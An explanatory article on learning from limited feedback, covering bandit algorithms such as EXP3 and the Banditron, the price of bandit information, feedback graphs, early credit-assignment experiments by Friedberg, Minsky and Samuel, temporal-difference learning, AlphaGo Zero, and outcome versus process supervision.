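The variance of the estimate is x²(1/p − 1), where x is the option's reward and p is the probability of choosing it, so the variance grows without limit as p gets smaller. For an advert that would earn a click (x = 1), the standard deviation is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01, whereas with full feedback it would be zero. The random choices in EXP3 keep p from falling below γ/K, where γ is the exploration rate and K is the number of options, so no single result can multiply a weight by more than e.

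EXP3's regret averages about √T if one ignores K, but Auer and colleagues calculate that it could reach about T^(3/4) in an unlucky run. Over a million rounds, that would be a regret of about 31,600 instead of 1,000. Their modified algorithm, EXP3.P, adds a bonus to each action's estimate, with larger bonuses for actions the learner rarely chooses. This makes low regret very likely in any one run as well as on average.

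### The cost in regret

The best-known bounds on the average regret are

√((T/2) ln K) with full feedback, and

√(2TK ln K) with bandit feedback.

Auer and colleagues originally proved the second bound with a constant of 2.63 in place of √2. The smaller constant comes from a later version of EXP3 that counts losses (1 minus the reward) and leaves out the deliberate random choices. It doesn't need them because an untried action has an estimated loss of 0, the best possible, so its probability rises relative to the others. When the algorithm counts rewards, an untried action has an estimated reward of 0, the worst possible, so the algorithm needs the deliberate random choices to make sure the action gets tried.

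Both bounds come from the same trade-off. With full feedback, the regret of exponential weights is at most

(ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of starting with even weights, which a larger step size reduces. The second is the cost of reacting to every result, which a larger step size increases. Setting η = √(8 ln K/T) makes the two equal and gives the first bound. With bandit feedback, the second term depends on the squares of the estimates, each weighted by the probability p of its action. An action with loss x contributes p × p × (x/p)² = x² on average, because the learner observes it with probability p. Adding up K actions gives at most K, so the regret is at most

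(ln K)/η + ηKT/2,

and the best step size gives the second bound. The extra K is thus the variance that comes from dividing by small probabilities.

Auer and colleagues also proved that, when T is at least K, no method can keep its average regret below √(KT)/20 for every set of rewards. To see where √(KT) comes from, suppose every advert has a click rate of 50%, except for one with 53%. If the website divides a million visitors evenly among 1,000 adverts, each advert gets 1,000 visitors. A click rate measured on 1,000 people is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points, so about 30 ordinary adverts will reach 53% by luck. With full feedback, the site would measure every advert on all million visitors, with a typical error of 0.05 points, and the best advert would be obvious. The even split shows ordinary adverts to nearly all the visitors, so it loses about 30,000 clicks, which is close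 to √(KT). A website that drops poor adverts early can do better than an even split, but only by a constant factor in the worst case.

For a million rounds, the bounds are as follows:

| Actions (K) | Full feedback, at most | Bandit feedback, at most | Bandit feedback, worst case at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,070 | 6,790 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 1,860 | 117,500 | 1,580 |
| 10,000 | 2,150 | 429,000 | 5,000 |

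With 1,000 adverts, the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 0.2 clicks per hundred visitors with full feedback and about 12 with bandit feedback. These upper bounds differ by a factor of 2√K, or about 63. The number of visitors needed to learn differs by a larger factor, 4K. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 click per hundred visitors, the website needs about 34,500 visitors with full feedback and 138 million with bandit feedback.

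These figures are guarantees, and the true worst cases may be lower. For 1,000 actions, the proven minimum for bandit feedback is below the maximum for full feedback, so these bounds alone do not prove that bandit feedback is worse. They do for 10,000 actions, because the bandit minimum of 5,000 is above the full-feedback maximum of 2,150. The worst case for bandit feedback certainly grows with √K, and only the constants and the logarithm were in doubt. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed the logarithm from the bandit upper bound in 2009 by using a different formula for the probabilities.

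Regret can also be much lower if each advert's click rate stays fixed as T grows. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed that it can then grow as slowly as ln T. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which uses click rates that get closer together as T grows, so that they are always just too close to tell apart.

### The Banditron

A program that names animals in photographs needs a rule that gives different answers for different photographs, so the useful comparison is with the best such rule, not the best single answer. EXP4, an extension of EXP3, has regret of order √(KT ln N) against the best of N rules. This regret grows slowly with N, which appears only inside a logarithm. But EXP4 has to keep a weight for every rule, which is impossible for most classes of rules people use in practice.

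*Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) gave a practical method for one important class of predictors. The method builds on the Perceptron, a simple learner that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. The Perceptron describes each example by a list of numbers x, keeps a list of weights for each label, and predicts the label whose weights give x the highest score. After a mistake, it adds x to the weights of the correct label and subtracts x from those of the predicted label. If the feedback doesn't reveal the correct label, the Perceptron can do only the subtraction.

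The Banditron algorithm usually predicts the label with the highest score, but in a fraction γ of rounds it picks a label uniformly at random. It always subtracts the input x from the weights of the top-scoring label. If its guess was right, it also adds x/P to the weights of the guessed label, where P is the probability of making that guess.

Suppose there are ten names, γ is 0.1, and "stork" has the highest score for a photograph of a heron. The Banditron guesses "stork" with probability 0.91 and each other name with probability 0.01. Whatever it guesses, it subtracts x from the weights for "stork". If it guesses "heron", the feedback is "right", and it also adds 100x to the weights for "heron". On average it adds x to "heron" and subtracts x from "stork", as the Perceptron would, but its additions to "heron" are rare and large.

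These jumps make the guarantee much weaker. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly by a clear margin, the Perceptron makes at most D mistakes, however long the sequence is, where D measures the size of those weights. The Banditron's bound is of order √(KDT), which grows with the number of rounds T. Kakade and colleagues also proved that a finite bound is possible with right-or-wrong feedback, but their method is far too slow to run.

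The Perceptron and the Banditron were tested on three data sets. On a million artificial documents in nine classes that a linear rule could separate perfectly, the Perceptron's error rate fell in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of examples seen, and the Banditron's fell roughly in proportion to 1/T^0.55, slightly faster than the theory predicted. On similar data with 5% of the labels wrong, the Perceptron ended with an error rate of 10% and the Banditron with 13%. On 673,768 Reuters news stories with four possible topics, the Perceptron ended at 5.3% and the Banditron at 16.3%.

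The Banditron's results probably make it look slightly better than it is, because they use the value of γ that worked best on each dataset. On the news stories, it guessed at random 5% of the time, which explains less than 4 of the 11 percentage points between the two learners. Most of the rest comes from slower learning. The gap was large even with only four labels and more than half a million examples. The Banditron's error rate was still falling about as fast as the Perceptron's when the data ran out.

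Its guarantee is weaker still when no linear rule is perfect, because the bound on excess mistakes then grows as T^(2/3). Kakade and colleagues asked whether an efficient algorithm could reduce this to √T. *Newtron* presented one a few years later, measuring regret by a smoother loss than the number of mistakes.

### The price in mistakes

The comparison is simplest when one of N known rules is always right and the learner only has to find it. A learner that sees the correct label after each prediction can use the majority method that Angluin described, predicting the label that the largest number of remaining rules choose. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

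Kakade and colleagues point out that the same method works with right-or-wrong feedback. A mistake eliminates only the rules that chose the rejected label. Since the learner guessed the most popular of K labels, those rules make up at least 1/K of the rules remaining. Starting with N rules, the learner therefore makes at most K ln N mistakes. With ten labels and a million rules, the limit is 138 mistakes, compared with 19 when the learner is shown the correct label.

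Counting rules does not work for infinite classes, so theorists compare mistake limits instead. If the best learner makes at most M mistakes when it sees the correct labels, the limit when it learns only whether each guess was right is M multiplied by a factor called the price of bandit information. Peter Auer and Philip Long proved in 1999 that this factor is at most of order K log K, where K is the number of possible labels. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) gives an explicit limit of 8K log K.

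The proof turns a learner that needs labels into one that does not, by making copies of it and telling each copy a different story. A simple version goes as follows:

1. Start with one copy of the learner that needs labels, and give it a weight of 1.
2. Predict the label with the most weight behind it, adding up the weights of the copies that choose it.
3. If the prediction is right, change nothing.
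4. If it is wrong, replace each copy that chose it with K − 1 new ones. Tell each new copy that a different one of the remaining labels was correct, and give it 1/(2(K − 1)) of the old copy's weight.

After each mistake, the copies that chose the rejected label lose half their combined weight. They had at least 1/K of the total weight, so the total falls by at least a fraction 1/(2K). After m mistakes, the total is at most e^(−m/(2K)).

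One line of copies has always heard the truth. It has made at most M mistakes, because that is the guarantee for the original learner, so the program has replaced it at most M times. Its weight is therefore at least 1/(2K)^M, which can't exceed the total. Combining the two limits gives

m ≤ 2K ln(2K) × M.

For ten labels, the factor is about 60. The argument proves what is possible, but it would be impractical to run as a program because the number of copies can grow enormously.

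Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, credit Long and Jesse Geneson with showing that a learner without randomness cannot avoid the log K factor in some classes. The paper then proves that randomness removes this factor, so right-or-wrong feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most order K. In some cases the increase is that large. Suppose the learner sees the same photograph repeatedly and has no idea which of K names is right. With labels it makes at most one mistake, but with only right-or-wrong feedback it makes (K − 1)/2 on average, even if it never repeats a wrong guess.

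Randomness can help a learner more when it is told only whether its answer was right or wrong. If the learner sees the correct label, randomness can at most halve the worst-case number of mistakes. With right-or-wrong feedback, Filmus and colleagues found classes in which randomness reduces that number by a factor of order K.

### When the price falls

In practice, even the best rule in the class usually makes mistakes, so theorists go back to measuring regret. Daniely and Halbertal showed that right-or-wrong feedback multiplies regret by at most about √K compared with seeing the answer. Their proof that the factor can be this large used examples with many correct labels, but most classification tasks have only one correct label per example.

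A single correct label helps because "right" then also reveals that every other label is wrong. It also reduces the variance. The factor K in the bandit bound came from adding up the squared losses of K actions, but if the learner counts rewards, only one label has a reward and the sum is 1. Unfortunately, reward estimates are occasionally huge, and they make exponential weights unstable. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, fixed this by adding a penalty that keeps the probability of every rule away from zero. The penalty costs an amount of regret proportional to the number of rules N. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest possible regret is the smaller of

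N + √T and √(KT ln N).

With 1,000 labels, a million rounds and 5,000 rules, the first expression is 6,000 and the second is about 92,000. When there are few rules and many rounds, the disadvantage of right-or-wrong feedback almost disappears. It returns in full with more than about √(KT) rules, which is about 32,000 here. A neural network can represent far more rules than that, so this result is of little help for neural networks.

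Right-or-wrong feedback is less of a handicap if mistakes during training do not matter and the learner only has to end up with a good rule. A learner that sees the correct labels needs about 1/ε² examples to bring its error rate within ε of the best rule in the class. With right-or-wrong feedback, it can guess evenly at random among the K labels and use only the examples it guesses correctly. This takes K times as many examples, and for years it looked like the best possible. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* that about K⁹ + 1/ε² examples are enough, so when ε is small enough, the learner needs about as many examples as it would with labels.

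In the first phase of their method, the learner guesses at random until it has collected enough correct labels to construct a mixture of rules to guess from later. It chooses the mixture so that no rule in the class often predicts labels that the mixture would rarely guess. In the second phase, half of its guesses come from this mixture and half are random. It divides each success by the probability of the guess, as in EXP3, and keeps the rule with the best total. The variance of these estimates no longer depends on K.

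With 1,000 labels, K⁹ is 10²⁷, so the theorem was useless for any realistic amount of data. *From Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits to Bandit List Classification* (2025) lowered the power to seven. Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, then settled the question apart from logarithmic factors, with a bound of 1/ε² + K/ε and a proof that no method can do better. The table shows these expressions for 1,000 labels, leaving out constants and logarithms:

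| Allowed excess error (ε) | With labels | Right-or-wrong, random guessing | Right-or-wrong, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 million | 110,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 billion | 2 million |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 100 billion | 110 million |

The ratio of examples needed with right-or-wrong feedback to examples needed when the learner sees the answer falls from 11 to 2 and then to 1.1. When no rule is perfect, a learner needs so many examples to tell nearly equal rules apart that searching for the correct labels adds little to the total.

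If a perfect rule exists, a learner that sees the labels needs only about 1/ε examples. A learner with right-or-wrong feedback then spends most of its examples searching for the correct labels, and can again need on the order of K times as many. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of examples such a learner needs for each class of rules, up to logarithmic factors. The number depends on how many alternative labels the class allows for each example when the labels of the others are known, summed over a set of examples. The paper's algorithm, ListCascade, first guesses among all K labels and learns a rule that narrows each example down to about K/2 candidates. It then guesses only among those candidates until it can halve the list again, and repeats this until one label is left.

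If an example has several correct labels, "right" reveals only one of them and "wrong" rules out one label. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that, when the set of possible labels is finite, these replies are enough to learn any class that could be learned from seeing all the correct labels. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) studies questions about sets of labels. Like the halving questions about "Casabianca", these can rule out many labels at once.

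### Between one result and all of them

Many learners see the result of their own action and of some, but not all, of the alternatives. A shop that sells a coat at £80 knows that the customer would also have bought it at £70. Shie Mannor and Ohad Shamir proposed describing these cases with a feedback graph. Each action is a point, and an arrow from one action to another means that choosing the first reveals the reward of the second. With bandit feedback, each action has an arrow only to itself, while full feedback gives every action arrows to all actions, including itself.

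If the learner always sees its own reward, its lowest possible regret is about √(αT), where α is the largest number of actions with no arrows between any two of them. Suppose the 1,000 adverts fall into 20 groups, and a visitor's response to one advert reveals their response to every other advert in its group. Then α is 20, and √(αT) is about 4,500 for a million visitors, compared with 31,600 if each response revealed nothing about other adverts. The learner can use a version of EXP3 that divides each observed reward by the probability of observing it, which may be much higher than the probability of choosing that action.

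Alon and colleagues also studied learners that do not always see their own reward, and found three levels of difficulty:

- Regret of order √T is possible if, for every action, the learner sees its reward either whenever it chooses that action or whenever it chooses any other.
- Regret grows as T^(2/3) if every action is observable but at least one fails that condition.
- Regret grows in proportion to T if no choice ever reveals the reward of some action.

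A fruit seller who decides whether to ship apples or throw them out is in the first group. The seller learns whether an apple was good by tasting it, but tastes only the ones thrown out. A bad apple causes a loss only if it is shipped, so each tasting reveals the result of both actions. A police officer who patrols one of K places each day is also in the first group. The officer gets a report of the crimes everywhere else but never learns whether the patrol prevented one. Even so, the officer can learn about as fast as someone who sees everything.

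The T^(2/3) arises when the learner must give up reward to get information. Suppose one action always earns nothing but reveals the rewards of all the others, which reveal nothing themselves. After taking that action for the first 10,000 of a million rounds, the learner knows the average rewards to within about 0.01. It has given up at most 10,000 in reward, and an error of 0.01 per round loses about another 10,000 over the remaining rounds. Exploring more or less would increase one loss by more than it reduced the other. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is only 1,000.

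These results have two limits. Kocák and Carpentier (2023) point out in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* that the √(αT) rate had been proved only for more than α³ rounds, which is 8,000 rounds for 20 groups of adverts and a billion for 1,000 groups. They found the correct rate for every number of rounds and an algorithm that achieves it. The learner may also need to know the graph. Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2016) proved in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* that if the graph changes and the learner never sees all of it, the extra observations help when the rewards come from fixed probabilities but not against an adversary.

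### Learners that already know something

All these figures are for the worst case, in which the learner has no reason to prefer one answer to another. To prove that some examples must lead to many mistakes, Hanneke and colleagues draw the correct labels uniformly at random from the remaining alternatives, so the learner can only try them one by one. The theorems set no such minimum on the mistakes of a program that already recognises most birds.

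Some of the upper bounds account for earlier knowledge. If no rule in the class would label a photograph of a bird "trout", then "trout" need not count among that photograph's K possible labels. Vinod Raman and colleagues proved in 2023 that the regret bound can use, in place of K, the largest number of different labels that the rules in the class give to any single example. With 1,000 labels but only ten candidates for each photograph, the factor of √K falls from about 32 to about 3.

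Exponential weights can also start with unequal weights. If the best action starts with a share π of the total weight, ln(1/π) replaces ln K in both regret bounds. For 1,000 adverts and a million visitors, giving the best advert half the weight at the start lowers the bound from 1,860 to 590 with full feedback, and from 117,500 to 37,200 with bandit feedback. The bandit bound still contains the factor K because the bound must also hold when the initial preference is wrong. If the favoured advert is much better than the rest, the learner's regret will usually be far below the bound.

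A learner that guesses according to its own probabilities needs 1/p tries on average to get its first "right", where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is "heron" and there are 10,000 species to choose from. A program that gives every species the same probability needs 10,000 tries on average, and one that gives "heron" a probability of 0.3 needs between three and four. A program that starts out giving "stork" nearly all the probability and "heron" only one in a million needs a million tries, a hundred times as many as the program that treats all species equally.

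## Learning when the reward comes only at the end

A program that labels photographs gets feedback on every guess, but a chess player makes dozens of moves before getting a single result. In a passage that Minsky quoted in 1961, Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called it "extremely doubtful" that "win, lose or draw" for a whole game held enough information for any learning in the time available, and said that each game would have to yield far more.

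The arithmetic supports Newell. A result with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a player chooses among 30 legal moves 40 times in a game, a list of the right moves could carry up to 40 × log₂ 30, or about 196 bits.

Minsky agreed, and asked how to assign credit when a million decisions share one result. A machine could give each decision a millionth of the credit, but he thought this worked only if the decisions were largely independent. He also thought that machines built this way could solve only easy problems.

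Even independent decisions take many trials to learn. Suppose each of a million decisions adds or subtracts one point, and the machine makes each by tossing a coin. Changing one decision changes the total by two points, but luck changes it by about 1,000 from one play to the next. The machine can compare the average total after each choice, but it needs about a million plays before the typical error in that comparison falls to two points. If it is told only whether the total was above or below zero, it needs about 1.6 million. It can use the same plays to evaluate all the decisions at once. If the value of one decision depends on the others, there may be no separate effect to measure.

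### Friedberg's program-writing machine

Richard Friedberg ran into this problem in the summer of 1957, while a medical student working at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie. He wanted a computer to write its own programs by trial and error. He used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner".

Friedberg's learner generated a random program of 64 instructions for a small task, such as computing the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and storing the answer in a given place. The teacher reported only whether the program had worked. For each of the 64 locations, the learner favoured the instruction that had most often been part of a successful program.

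The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but Minsky said it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would. Friedberg reported "limited success". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he said that he was not satisfied with how the machine had succeeded, and that he was as close to his ultimate goal as the person who discovered that paper sticks to a comb was to inventing radio.

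One explanation, which both Minsky and Friedberg's team gave, was that the machine's changes to its program were too small. Changing one instruction in a broken program usually leaves it broken, so the machine gets the same feedback as before and can't tell whether the change helped. Minsky called this the mesa phenomenon, after flat-topped hills, because performance stays level over large areas and then changes abruptly.

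Minsky also blamed credit assignment. Suppose a program works only if its first two instructions are both of type A or both of type B. Random programs that start with A succeed half the time, as do those that start with B. The same holds for the second instruction, so separate tallies for each position show no difference between A and B. Only a tally of pairs would reveal the pattern. Minsky therefore argued that credit for a working program should go to groups of instructions that perform a function together.

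Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, improved the program and compared versions that scored single instructions with versions that did not. The versions with scoring did better, and the team concluded that scoring can help a machine learn. Minsky rejected this conclusion, arguing that the improvements had merely made the search more random, which brought its performance back up towards chance. He wanted results better than chance before calling it learning.

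The two sides were making different comparisons. Scoring could have helped this machine even if the machine as a whole was worse than blind search. But Minsky's comparison, with blind search, is the right one for deciding whether the method is useful, and by his account even the improved system did slightly worse than chance. Both sides agreed that it worked to split a problem into parts and solve them in order of difficulty. Minsky pointed out that this successful experiment used no reinforcement.

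### Subgoals and graded lessons

Newell also proposed splitting the problem up. A chess program might set a goal of winning a knight and a subgoal of pinning it against the king. If it wins the knight, it reinforces the rule that suggested the pin, without waiting for the end of the game. The program can also check its predictions of the opponent's replies against the actual replies, and use each tactic it constructs to test its rules for finding tactics. Newell argued that the information available for learning grows with the number of such mechanisms.

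Subgoals shorten the search for the same reason that judging one word at a time helped the child learn "Casabianca". If a task has three parts and a random attempt at each succeeds one time in 1,000, rewarding each part cuts the average number of attempts from a billion to about 3,000.

A teacher can get much the same effect by setting problems in a graded sequence. Minsky wanted the machine to be able to solve the first problem in reasonable time with the methods it already had, and each later problem by simply combining earlier methods. He thought the only alternatives were to build in advanced abilities from the start or to search on the scale of biological evolution. The teacher has to choose the sequence carefully, because a machine that builds on a poor early generalisation may later have to translate or abandon everything it stored in those terms.

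Both remedies depend on knowledge from outside the machine, because someone has to know that pinning a knight is useful or that one problem prepares a learner for another. Minsky suggested that a machine might partly avoid this need by "maturing" slowly, so that its own limits would keep it on simple problems at first.

### Secondary reinforcement

Minsky also proposed a machine that would learn to reward itself. It has an extra unit, U, that records which signals from the surroundings tend to come just before a reward. When one of those signals appears again, U itself rewards the learner. This secondary reinforcement follows the principle behind Turing's prediction, around 1951, that machines would come to treat things that accompany pleasure as desirable.

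Suppose a robot gets a reward for reaching its charger, and it always passes a red door just before it gets there. U learns to reward the robot for reaching the door. If U's own rewards can also train U, it next learns to reward the robot for reaching the corridor that leads to the door, and so on back towards the start. The robot can then learn from each part of the trip. A machine that could predict the results of its actions could also plan, because U could rate those results before the machine acted.

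U's rewards may become independent of the trainer's. If the robot can walk back and forth between the door and the corridor, each place may keep increasing the other's value even though the robot never reaches the charger. Minsky thought this feedback loop was a profound difficulty and warned that the machine's values might drift. A later method, temporal-difference learning, deals with the problem by subtracting the reward the learner already expected.

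### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that learned after every move, without waiting for the result of the game. The program scored each board position by adding up features such as mobility and control of the centre, each multiplied by a coefficient. It also looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards from those scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program.

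Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of 9 and −4, and another allows replies that lead to 3 and 5. The opponent would choose the reply that leads to −4 after the first move and the one that leads to 3 after the second, so the program chooses the second move. The current position gets a backed-up score of 3.

The program compared this figure with the score it had saved for the position at its previous turn. If the saved score was −2, the difference, which Samuel called delta, is +5. The saved score was apparently too low, so features that had raised it should count for more and features that had lowered it for less. The program kept a running correlation between each feature and the sign of delta, and set the coefficients from these correlations. It ignored very small deltas and gave extra weight to those that involved a gain or loss of pieces.

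Samuel's program used later evaluations to correct earlier ones. Later evaluations are usually more accurate because they reflect positions further into the game, and Samuel observed that a perfect version of this method would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end.

However, a program trained only to make two evaluations agree could do so perfectly by scoring every position as zero. Samuel prevented this by keeping the term for piece advantage fixed. The programmer had to choose the term's sign, and reversing it would have trained the program to lose its pieces, which is the goal in "give-away" checkers.

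Samuel also used the final results of games. One copy of his program, Alpha, learned as it played, while its opponent, Beta, kept the same scoring rule for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's rule. After Alpha lost three games, the program usually set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero to move it away from a bad set of values. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Barto notes, however, that it did not reach the level of expert players.

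Small details could upset this kind of learning. After changing the coefficients, the program had to recalculate the score it saved for the next comparison. When Samuel skipped this step in early versions, the coefficients swung back and forth, as an electrical circuit can when its feedback loop has a long delay.

### A cart, a pole and a failure signal

Donald Michie, who built MENACE, went on to a task with no natural end except failure. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs on a short track. At every moment the controller has to push the cart left or right. Its only feedback is a signal when the pole tips too far or the cart reaches the end of the track.

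Michie and R. A. Chambers published their controller, BOXES, in 1968. It divides the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a box, much like one of MENACE's matchboxes, and each box holds a choice of left or right. When a trial ends, the controller calculates how long the pole stayed up after each visit to each box it used. For each box, it keeps one average for left and one for right, giving older trials less weight, and usually chooses the direction with the longer average. If a box has averaged 310 time steps after a push left and 190 after a push right, the controller will usually push left.

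This spreads credit sensibly, because a push shortly before a failure gets a short lifetime. But the boxes learn only when the pole falls, so the controller gets less feedback as it improves. A push's lifetime also depends on every other box, so a good push gets a bad record if a bad push in a neighbouring box follows it.

Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson returned to the pole-balancing problem in 1983 with two learning elements in place of one. One element, the actor, chose the pushes. The other, the critic, learned to predict failure and used changes in its predictions to give the actor an evaluation at every step. This arrangement is now called actor-critic learning.

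### The temporal-difference error

The critic's rule belongs to a family that Sutton named temporal-difference methods, or TD for short. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, explain a slightly simplified version. The quantity to predict is the return, which adds up all later rewards and gives less weight to distant ones:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. Let V be the critic's current estimate of the return from a situation. One way to correct V(now) is to wait for the whole return and use it as a label. The critic can instead wait one step, take the reward r that arrives, and use its own estimate for everything after that. The estimate for the rest is γV(next), so the error is

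δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

The critic changes V(now) by a fraction α of this error. As in Samuel's program, a later evaluation corrects an earlier one, but here the correction also includes any reward that arrives, which keeps the estimates tied to real rewards.

Consider a robot that passes through A, B and C and then reaches its charger, where it receives a reward of 1. There are no other rewards. Let γ be 0.9, let α be 0.5, and let every estimate start at zero. The estimates after each trip are in brackets:

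| Trip | Error from A to B | Error from B to C | Error from C to the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (A = 0) | 0 (B = 0) | 1 (C = 0.5) |
| 2 | 0 (A = 0) | 0.45 (B = 0.225) | 0.5 (C = 0.75) |
| 3 | 0.2025 (A = 0.101) | 0.45 (B = 0.45) | 0.25 (C = 0.875) |

On the first trip, only C gains value. On the second, the step from B to C produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, although no reward arrives on that step. On the third, A gains some value too. After many trips, the estimates for A, B and C approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the errors approach zero.

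The actor uses the same error as its reward. Suppose that after long training the robot turns at B into a dead end, whose value is zero. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so the actor receives a punishment immediately. V(now) has the same role as the baseline in REINFORCE, because it is what the learner usually gets from that situation.

On the pole task, the reward was −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the critic values a safe box at −0.2 and a dangerous one at −0.8, with γ = 0.95. Moving from the safe box to the dangerous one gives an error of 0.95 × (−0.8) + 0.2 = −0.56, and moving back gives 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.8 = +0.61. The actor therefore learns from every near miss. The actor and critic also kept a fading record of recent activity, so an error applied to the last few decisions as well as the latest one.

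Barto, Sutton and Anderson tested their actor-critic system against BOXES, using the same 162 boxes for both. They gave each system ten runs of up to 100 trials and stopped any run that reached 500,000 time steps, about 2.8 hours of simulated balancing. Almost all the actor-critic runs reached that limit, but only one BOXES run did. The exact margin means little because the team built both versions and tested them on a single task, but the difference was large and the reason for it is clear.

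Neuroscientists later found a pattern like that of temporal-difference errors in animals' brains. Barto recounts that Wolfram Schultz's laboratory found that dopamine-producing neurons respond strongly to a reward only when it is unexpected. As an animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, the burst of activity moves from the reward to the cue. The errors in the table move backwards in the same way.

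### Where the critic's information comes from

The critic turns one reward into many evaluations, but it adds no outside information about the reward, because it calculates its estimates from earlier rewards and observed transitions between situations. Turing's limit, in its corrected form, still applies to what the learner can find out about what its trainer wants. If the trainer mistakenly rewards the robot for reaching a broken charger, the critic will spread that mistake back to A.

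The critic makes better use of the information. Suppose a game player reaches a new position and then moves into a familiar one from which it has lost 90 games out of 100, but this time it wins. A learner that judges positions only by final results will record one win in one game for the new position. A TD learner will rate the new position close to the familiar one, at about one win in ten, which is much more likely to be right. Barto and colleagues report Sutton's finding that a target that includes the critic's estimate is often closer to the true average return than the return that actually followed.

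The transitions also carry information about how the world works. If the robot finds a new passage from A to C, it only has to walk through it once to learn that the passage is valuable, because it already knows the value of C.

Spreading values backwards is also the basis of dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. The method calculates the best decisions exactly, but it requires the probability of every transition and repeated passes through every possible situation. In the representation used by Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon, backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto estimated that one pass through them would have taken the fastest computers of the time more than 1,000 years. TD-Gammon used a neural network as its critic and learned from the positions that came up in games against itself. After a million or more games, it played nearly as well as the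 world's best players.

### Newell's claim and AlphaZero

TD-Gammon's success already counted against Newell's argument, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was a stronger test. It learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Each side makes roughly a hundred moves in a game of Go, and the program's only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end. DeepMind reported in 2017 that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version played 29 million games in 40 days. AlphaZero, a more general program, used 44 million games to learn chess, 24 million for shogi (Japanese chess) and 140 million for Go.

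Each result carries at most one bit, so 4.9 million games carry at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. AlphaGo Zero got much more out of each game by searching before every move:

1. A neural network looks at the position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The program explores 1,600 continuations. It favours moves that the network considers probable, moves that have led to good estimates so far, and moves that it has seldom tried.
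3. The share of the continuations that begin with each move becomes that move's target probability.
4. The program picks a move according to these shares and repeats the process until the game ends.
5. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the targets from the search, and moves its estimate for each position towards the final result.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search finds a strong reply by the opponent to the first move, and explores the three moves 400, 1,120 and 80 times. The targets are each move's share of these 1,600 visits, or 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05. The network gets a correction to all three probabilities at this position, and a similar one at each of the other 200 or so positions in the game. These targets work like labels, although the program calculated them itself and some are wrong.

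At first the network's estimates are worthless, and the search gives a certain result only where it reaches the end of a game. The estimates become reliable first for positions just before the end. The search can then use them to evaluate earlier positions, so knowledge spreads backwards as it did from the charger.

The extra information comes from the rules of Go, which the programmers built in. In principle, the rules determine the best move in every position, and the rules and the moves together determine the result of a game that the program plays against itself. The program gets no information from a teacher and lacks only computation. By contrast, a robot that has to find out what its owner wants cannot get the answer by searching, however long it searches.

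Newell was therefore wrong if he meant that a machine could not learn a complex game from results alone. But he was right that each game has to provide much more information than its result, and his proposal to add mechanisms that extract more fairly describes what the search does. His remark about available time scales was also reasonable, since Samuel's program took about 30 seconds per move, and at that speed 4.9 million games of 60 moves would have taken about 280 years.

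### Final results against step-by-step feedback

Like a game, a written solution to a mathematics problem has many steps and one answer to check. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives it on every step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares the two for training a program to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. In one of its examples, a legal assistant reasons in 12 steps, and process supervision requires somebody to mark each step as correct or incorrect.

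Marks on each step can carry more information than a single mark on the final answer. Suppose each of the 12 steps is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the answer is right only if every step is. The answer is then right 28% of the time, and a mark on it carries 0.86 bits. The 12 step marks together carry 5.6 bits and show where the mistakes are.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports one experiment in which marks on each step improved results by about 8% over marks on final answers. But learning from outcomes does not have to be much harder. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, it increases the number of examples needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, such as its square or cube, compared with learning from marks on each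 step. Many researchers had expected the increase to be exponential.

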